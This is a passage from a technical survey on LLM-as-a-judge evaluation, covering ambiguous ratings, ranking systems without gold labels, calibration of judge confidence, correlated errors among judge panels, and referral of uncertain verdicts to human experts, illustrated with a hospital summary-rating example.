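Some texts remain ambiguous under any usable codebook. Forcing a label on them can distort whatever researchers calculate from the ratings, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If Yᵢ is 1 when text i has the property and Aᵢ is 1 when the text is ambiguous, the share θ of the N texts with the property lies between

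$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\,Y_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)\,Y_i + A_i\big]$$

The lower end of the range counts every ambiguous text as a "no", and the upper end counts every one as a "yes". Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of 200 summaries contain an unsupported claim. Fifty summaries are ambiguous, and 30 of the 150 clear ones contain such a claim. The share is then between 15% (30 of 200) and 40% (80 of 200).

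The researchers use disagreement among models as a first guess at which texts are ambiguous, so people only need to check a random subset. If people check one text in ten, each ambiguous text they find that the models missed counts as ten. This corrects the guess on average, but in a small sample one chance find can noticeably shift the result.

The range is valid only if the labels on the clear texts are right and all the ambiguous texts have been found. Missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, whereas labelling a clear text as ambiguous only widens it, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible. The method is simplest for yes-or-no labels and averages. For a 1-to-5 rating, a similar range could use the lowest and highest scores that experts consider defensible for each text.

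### Ranking without gold labels

A judge's scores may put groups of texts in the right order even without gold labels. For example, a hospital might have only a judge's scores to compare how well two AI systems write summaries. Whether we can recover the true order from such scores depends on the number of score levels.

The analysis assumes that every summary has one true level, and that the judge's errors depend only on that level and not on which system wrote the summary. With two levels, good and bad, let t be the true share of good summaries from a system. The judge passes a good summary with probability b and a bad one with probability a. The share it passes is

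$$g = a + (b-a)\,t$$

If b is larger than a, g rises whenever t rises, so the system with more good summaries also has more passes. Even a weak judge can therefore rank two systems correctly. Suppose it passes 60% of good summaries and 50% of bad ones. If 80% of system A's summaries are good and 40% of system B's are, the judge passes 58% of A's and 54% of B's. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take well over a thousand summaries from each system.

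The order is unreliable if the judge treats the systems differently. If it favours B's longer sentences and passes an extra 5% of B's summaries, B comes out ahead with 59%. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's summaries in the G-Eval study, so such favouritism is a real possibility. The scores also don't show how many summaries are good, because a flawless judge would also pass 58% of A's summaries if 58% of them were good.

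With three levels, it can be impossible to recover even the order of the systems. Every possible mix of the scores 1, 2 and 3 is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for all 1s, all 2s and all 3s. This shape is called a simplex, and with only two levels it is a line segment. The judge's average mix of scores for texts at each true level gives three points, which are the corners of a smaller triangle. Each system's mix of scores is a point inside that smaller triangle, and its position relative to the corners gives the system's true mix of levels. But the scores alone aren't enough to locate those corners. Moving one corner of the triangle can reverse the order of the systems, whereas moving the ends of a line segment changes only the distances between them, as long as the ends don't switch places.

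The table gives an example with 100 summaries from each system. In one case, the judge makes no errors. In the other, it gives a 1 to a quarter of the average summaries, which deserve a 2, and rates all the others correctly.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, judge's scores | 25 | 60 | 15 | 1.90 |
| System B, judge's scores | 37 | 30 | 33 | 1.96 |
| System A, true levels if the judge is severe | 5 | 80 | 15 | 2.10 |
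| System B, true levels if the judge is severe | 27 | 40 | 33 | 2.06 |

System B is better if the judge makes no errors, but system A is better if the judge is severe, because A wrote more of the average summaries that the judge marked down. The scores would be the same in either case, so collecting more of them would not show which system is better.

Outside information can settle whether A or B is ahead. If the judge's only error is marking down summaries that deserve a 2, B is ahead when the judge does this to fewer than one in six of them, and A is ahead above that rate. Testing the judge on a few dozen summaries that experts agree deserve a 2 might show whether its error rate is above or below one in six. Without that test, the hospital can at least report that the order depends on an error rate it does not know.

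Expert rubrics with five or seven levels have the same problem and give a judge more ways to err. Converting the scores to pass or fail does not fully solve it. Suppose a 2 counts as a pass. The severe judge would then pass 79% of A's summaries that deserve to pass and 86% of B's, because more of A's are borderline. Its error rates would differ between the systems, which breaks the assumption that made the two-level case work. The judge still ranks the systems correctly here, passing 75 of A's summaries and 63 of B's, but with other numbers it might not.

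The analysis assumes that each summary has one true level, and rating indeterminacy undermines that assumption. If a 2 and a 3 are both defensible for a summary, the system that wrote it has no single true mix of levels across its summaries to recover. Even where the analysis applies, it ranks systems and does not measure confidence in the score of a single summary.

### What consistency checks can rule out

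Even without gold labels, consistency checks can prove that a judge makes errors. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and a judge changes its choice in 20% of pairs when the two answers switch places. One of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 10% of all its verdicts are wrong. The Sage checks expose contradictions of this kind. Similarly, if a text has one correct score, a judge that gives it a 2 and then a 4 must be wrong at least once. *Rating Roulette* adds that such inconsistency makes it hard even to measure how good a judge is.

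The proof holds only if there is one correct answer. If both answers in a pair are equally good, or if a 2 and a 4 are both defensible ratings, the judge may have given contradictory ratings without making an error. The inconsistency would still be a problem for a student whose grade depends on which run the school happened to use.

Passing the checks shows much less. A judge that scored essays only by word count would give the same scores on every run, even if the prompt were reworded. It would also keep its verdict when two essays switched places, and rank any set of essays without contradiction. The item response theory framework would not expose the problem either, because that method estimates a text's quality from the judge's own scores and would therefore treat length as quality.

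The two-level formula shows why more checks of this kind cannot establish whether a judge usually passes good summaries or bad ones. Swapping a with b and replacing t with 1 − t leaves g unchanged. A judge that usually passes good summaries therefore produces the same scores as one that usually passes bad summaries, if the true shares of good and bad summaries are also reversed. Both judges could be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not distinguish them. Agreement among several judges does not distinguish them either if the judges share a preference, for example for long essays.

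Experts can help validate a judge's ratings even when they disagree on the score. Some doctors may give the clinical summary a 2 and others a 3, but nearly all would agree that adding the overdue kidney test improves it. If the judge's score does not rise after that change, it fails to reflect an improvement that matters to nearly all of them.

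## How well a model's uncertainty about a rating can be trusted

A hospital that uses an LLM to rate summaries could have its doctors check only the ratings the LLM is unsure about. This works if the LLM is less certain of its bad ratings than of its good ones. If it is equally certain of both, the doctors will spend their time on the wrong summaries.

A judge's confidence is normally considered calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. When experts disagree and no single score is correct, calibration needs a different standard.

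### What the confidence should match

Suppose ten doctors score the clinical summary for thoroughness. Six give it a 2, three give it a 3 and one gives it a 4. If a judge also gives it a 2, its confidence could mean the chance that a randomly chosen doctor agrees, which is 60%. For a judge that gives text X the score ŷ(X) with confidence c(X), calibration in this sense means

$$P\big(Y = \hat{y}(X) \mid c(X) = c\big) = c$$

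where Y is the score from a randomly chosen expert. One expert rating per text is enough to test this, provided there are many texts.

Many studies test whether a model's rating matches the one the majority of raters chose. If a model gives a 95% probability that most doctors would choose a 2, that figure may be well calibrated and still be far too high as the probability that any one doctor would choose a 2.

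Confidence can also refer to the whole spread of expert ratings. On a scale with K scores, the distance between the judge's score distribution and the experts' ratings of text x is

$$D(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|P_x(k) - Q_x(k)\big|$$

P_x(k) is the share of experts who give a score of k or lower, and Q_x(k) is the judge's probability of a score that low. D is the average number of points by which the judge's probability would have to move to match the experts' scores. Measuring D requires several expert ratings of each text.

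| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Confidence in a 2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | – | – |
| Judge R | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Judge S | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Judge R's confidence in a 2 is exactly right, but it expects the remaining doctors to score mostly lower when they actually score higher. Judge S is badly overconfident, yet its distribution is closer to the doctors'. (If experts may mark every score they consider defensible, the target for each score is the share of experts who accept it.)

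Researchers usually summarize the match between confidence and agreement as the expected calibration error. They group texts by confidence and average the gaps,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{c}_b - a_b\big|$$

where group b has n_b of the N texts, an average confidence of c̄_b and an agreement rate of a_b. Suppose a judge is 90% confident on 60 summaries, where experts agree 66% of the time, and 60% confident on 40 others, where they agree 55% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.16.

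A judge that reported 62% confidence for all 100 summaries would have an error close to zero, but the hospital could not use it to choose which to check. Studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the judge for one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared this with other methods on pairs of chatbot answers and pairs of summaries. The target was the text that most people preferred. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

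| Source of confidence | ECE, chatbot answers | AUROC, chatbot answers | ECE, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Five prompts, examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, examples with annotators' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

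The judge agreed with the majority on 72% of the chatbot pairs. Since its calibration error came mainly from overconfidence, its average stated confidence must have been around 94%. Its stated confidence also barely distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct.

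Stated confidence may reflect how willing a model is to commit to an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions with known answers, stated their confidence, and then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In 14 of 16 tests of models that reasoned first, stated confidence was more closely related to that choice than to correctness. The models still abstained more often on wrong answers than on correct ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

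Good calibration on clear cases may not carry over to ambiguous ones. *Cherry-pick Override* tested a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini on fact-checking, with "conflicting evidence" as one of four possible verdicts. On claims with one-sided evidence, the panel's calibration error was only 0.07. On 28 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, it chose a side with an average confidence of 0.90. Its average confidence in correct verdicts on one-sided claims was 0.93, so no confidence threshold could remove most of the errors without also removing many correct verdicts.

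A judge could instead estimate how confident the experts are. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a test of this on climate statements that experts had labeled with their confidence. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right label only 48.7% of the time.

### Token probabilities after written reasoning

The probability a model assigns to its verdict requires no extra question. If the judge reasons first, however, this probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write. The judge's overall probability of giving score y to text x is

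$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

where r is one possible chain of reasoning. Reading the probability after a single chain gives only p(y | x, r). Suppose six out of ten chains argue for a 2 and the other four argue for a 3. The judge's overall probability of a 2 is then 0.6, but after each chain the probability of the score it argued for may be close to 1.

*Cherry-pick Override* reports almost no uncertainty in the verdict probabilities of its judge, gpt-oss-120b, which had to write its reasoning and then its verdict in a fixed form. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 cases the judge chose a side although the benchmark label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them.

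These probabilities do not even show how stable the verdict is. When another hosting service ran the same model with the same prompt and claims, 62 of the 279 verdicts (22%) changed.

They also do not show that the model failed to notice the conflict. In a separate request that did not mention a verdict, the study asked judges whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. This check was not reliable enough for gpt-oss-120b.

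*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the verdict token copies the reasoning's conclusion. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite label, the model switched to that label and still gave it a probability close to 1. The paper describes the verdict token as an "extraction step". The token's probability shows how clearly the reasoning supports a verdict, not whether the reasoning is right.

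The reasoning may contain better signals of uncertainty. *VERDI* (2026) derives confidence from the structure of a judge's written checks of a claim against evidence, without calling the model again. On factual rubrics in a deployed system using GPT-5.4 mini, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88. The method needs a claim and evidence to check it against, so it may not suit a criterion such as coherence.

### Readings before the reasoning

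Researchers could avoid the influence of the reasoning by reading the verdict probabilities before the judge writes anything. But the judge might not have started with a verdict. If it would have started with "Let's compare", a program that reads only the probabilities of "X" and "Y" still returns one of them as the verdict.

Villuri and colleagues found that such forced readings mostly pick whichever answer comes first. For Qwen3 8B on one benchmark, forced readings raised the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers from 51% to 73%.

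Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten test settings, so checking accuracy alone could miss the problem. The study compared verdicts, not confidence levels, but a probability from a forced reading would apply to the same artificial choice.

Small details of the prompt affect how often judges begin with a verdict. Qwen3 8B did so in both orders on 51% of pairs when the answers were called X and Y, and on 68% when they were called 1 and 2. On a different benchmark, it did so on every pair. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting this rate, and suggest letting the judge write a full response whenever its first token would not be a verdict. They could measure the distortion only in small Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, because the other two judges nearly always began with a verdict.

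### Repeated reasoning and changed prompts

Sampling many chains of reasoning directly estimates the overall probability of a rating, p(y | x). If six of ten runs give the clinical summary a 2, the estimate is 0.6. An estimate from ten runs is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.15.

Repeating a rating doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time. In Stadler and colleagues' study, repetition would have suggested that Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly certain of its scores, although they often differed from the experts'.

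Even on questions with known answers, no method of measuring a model's uncertainty is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three signals of GPT-4.1 mini's uncertainty on 50 hard science questions. Agreement between repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21, and the probability the model gave to its answer being true 0.19. Stated confidence was the best signal for choosing which answers to keep, but with only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance. The paper concludes that none of the three is reliable enough on its own to decide when a model should abstain.

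Changing the prompt reveals a different kind of uncertainty. In Jung and colleagues' method, Simulated Annotators, the judge sees the same pair under several prompts, each with examples of a different annotator's choices. The confidence is the highest average probability of any verdict,

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

where E_j is the set of examples from annotator j. The researchers used five annotators with five examples each. As the table for GPT-4 Turbo shows, this cut the calibration error by more than half.

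Most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people. With random labels on the examples, the error on chatbot answers still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, compared with 0.095 for the annotators' own labels. Averaging thus accounts for about 85% of the gain there and 75% on the summaries. This is useful for a hospital with few expert ratings, but it also means lower overconfidence is weak evidence that the judge has learned how experts differ.

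### Judges that share errors

Disagreement among several judges can expose errors that one judge would repeat, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and an error meant disagreeing with the majority. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2.

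The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the other pairs.

When the judges reasoned in writing instead of answering with one word, the correlation rose to 0.456, which made the panel equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. The panel's accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, though the study tried only one chain-of-thought prompt.

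Some of these errors may be defensible minority readings, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Disagreement among the judges was also only weakly correlated with disagreement among people (0.30).

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on pairs of answers with known preferences. Here are three of them on the same 400 pairs:

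| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, although they come from different companies. Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation, but they report this test only for the small models.

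The panel with the fewest effective judges had the highest majority accuracy, so the effective number of judges measures a panel's independence, not its quality. This number matters most when someone treats agreement among judges as evidence. In up to 28% of the study's simulated comparisons, one set of answers scored significantly better when the researchers counted every vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each pair of answers once.

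Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, distinguish random variation in scores from uncertainty about how good the judges are. More data reduces only the first, so even a large panel cannot always rank AI systems correctly on scales with three or more levels. They address this by repeating the analysis under different assumptions about judge quality. The rankings held up on some benchmarks, such as one of news summaries, but not on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

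### Predicting which panel verdicts are wrong

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combined several of these signals to estimate how reliable each verdict was without using correct labels. For two of their five benchmarks, they ran a panel of five open-weight models, including OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 30B and Llama 4 Scout. Each model compared every pair of answers in both orders under a standard, a strict and an "evidence-first" rubric, making six conditions. The other three benchmarks reused existing verdicts from 6 or 17 judges.

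The method, SCUR, produces three warning signs for each item:

- U is high when the panel's estimated preference is close to even.
- C is high when the judges are unsure, or when a judge's probabilities differ from what the other judges' answers predict.
- S is high when changing the answer order or the rubric changes the preference.

Each sign becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, based on other items without labels. The risk score is

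$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\big]^{1/3}$$

In one case, every judge chose the same answer, although people preferred the other. The percentiles were 0.65 for U, 0.48 for C and almost 1 for S, which gave a risk score of 0.97. A measure based only on votes would have shown no risk.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, SCUR predicted wrong majority verdicts with an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best simpler measure, which uses only the judges' average probability. In the half of items with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% of verdicts were wrong using SCUR and 17.4% using the simpler measure. The improvement is small, and least certain on the two benchmarks with the new panel, where the test sets had only 83 and 40 items.

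Verdicts on low-risk items were still often wrong. On LLMBar, a test of how well answers follow instructions, the new panel was wrong on 37% of all items and 24% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The score only ranks items by risk, so a score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance of error.

The judges in the new panel had to answer with a single token, A or B, and even under the evidence-first rubric they were instructed to check the facts internally, so the results do not cover written reasoning. If these judges had reasoned in writing first, their verdict probabilities might all have been close to 0 or 1, in which case U and C would have reflected little more than the votes. SCUR might then need several chains of reasoning from each judge.

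### Referral of uncertain cases to experts

A judge can keep its confident verdicts and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person. Jung and colleagues' system does this with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses an acceptable disagreement rate α, and the system looks for a confidence threshold λ that satisfies

$$P\big(\hat{y}(X) = y_{\text{human}} \mid c(X) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

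The system finds λ using cases with known human preferences. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it for as long as those cases rule out a disagreement rate above α. The guarantee may fail with probability δ, because the sample of known cases could be unusually easy. If α and δ are both 0.1 and the judge accepts 100 known cases, it may disagree with people on at most five of them. Six disagreements, though below the 10% limit, would be too many to rule out a true rate above 10% with the required confidence.

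The test on summaries had a target of 90% agreement. Accepting every verdict that GPT-4 Turbo gave with at least 90% confidence covered 90% of the pairs but reached the target in only 42% of 1,000 random trials. The calibrated system passed pairs from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4 Turbo. It reached the target in 91% of trials but covered only 56% of the pairs, so people would have to judge the other 44%.

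The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The known cases must resemble the new ones. A new rubric, a different group of patients or an updated model can break this condition, so the hospital would need to recalibrate.
- Disagreement should become rarer as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated confidence can violate this assumption.
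- The human labels must represent what the user cares about. The system treats the majority choice as correct, so a 6-to-4 split counts the same as a unanimous preference.

The guarantee is also an average over all accepted cases. A judge could meet it even if most of its errors were in summaries for one medical specialty. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, warns that such guarantees do not certify that a verdict is correct.

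*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a step before referral. When the judge model is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still uncertain. This can help when the uncertainty comes from missing information, but it would not help when experts disagree on principle. The researchers tested the system on factual questions and set aside the cases meant for human review. Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system searches many pairs for the best one. They also report a more cautious version that corrects for this search.

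These systems judged pairs or gave yes-or-no verdicts, but the same procedure could apply to expert scores. The hospital could count a rating as acceptable if it is within one point of a randomly chosen doctor's score, and use that criterion to calibrate the threshold. It would still have to decide what to do with the referred cases. Two doctors picked at random from the ten who scored the clinical summary would agree on its score only 40% of the time, so if the hospital referred it to one doctor, the score would still be uncertain because it would depend on who was on duty.
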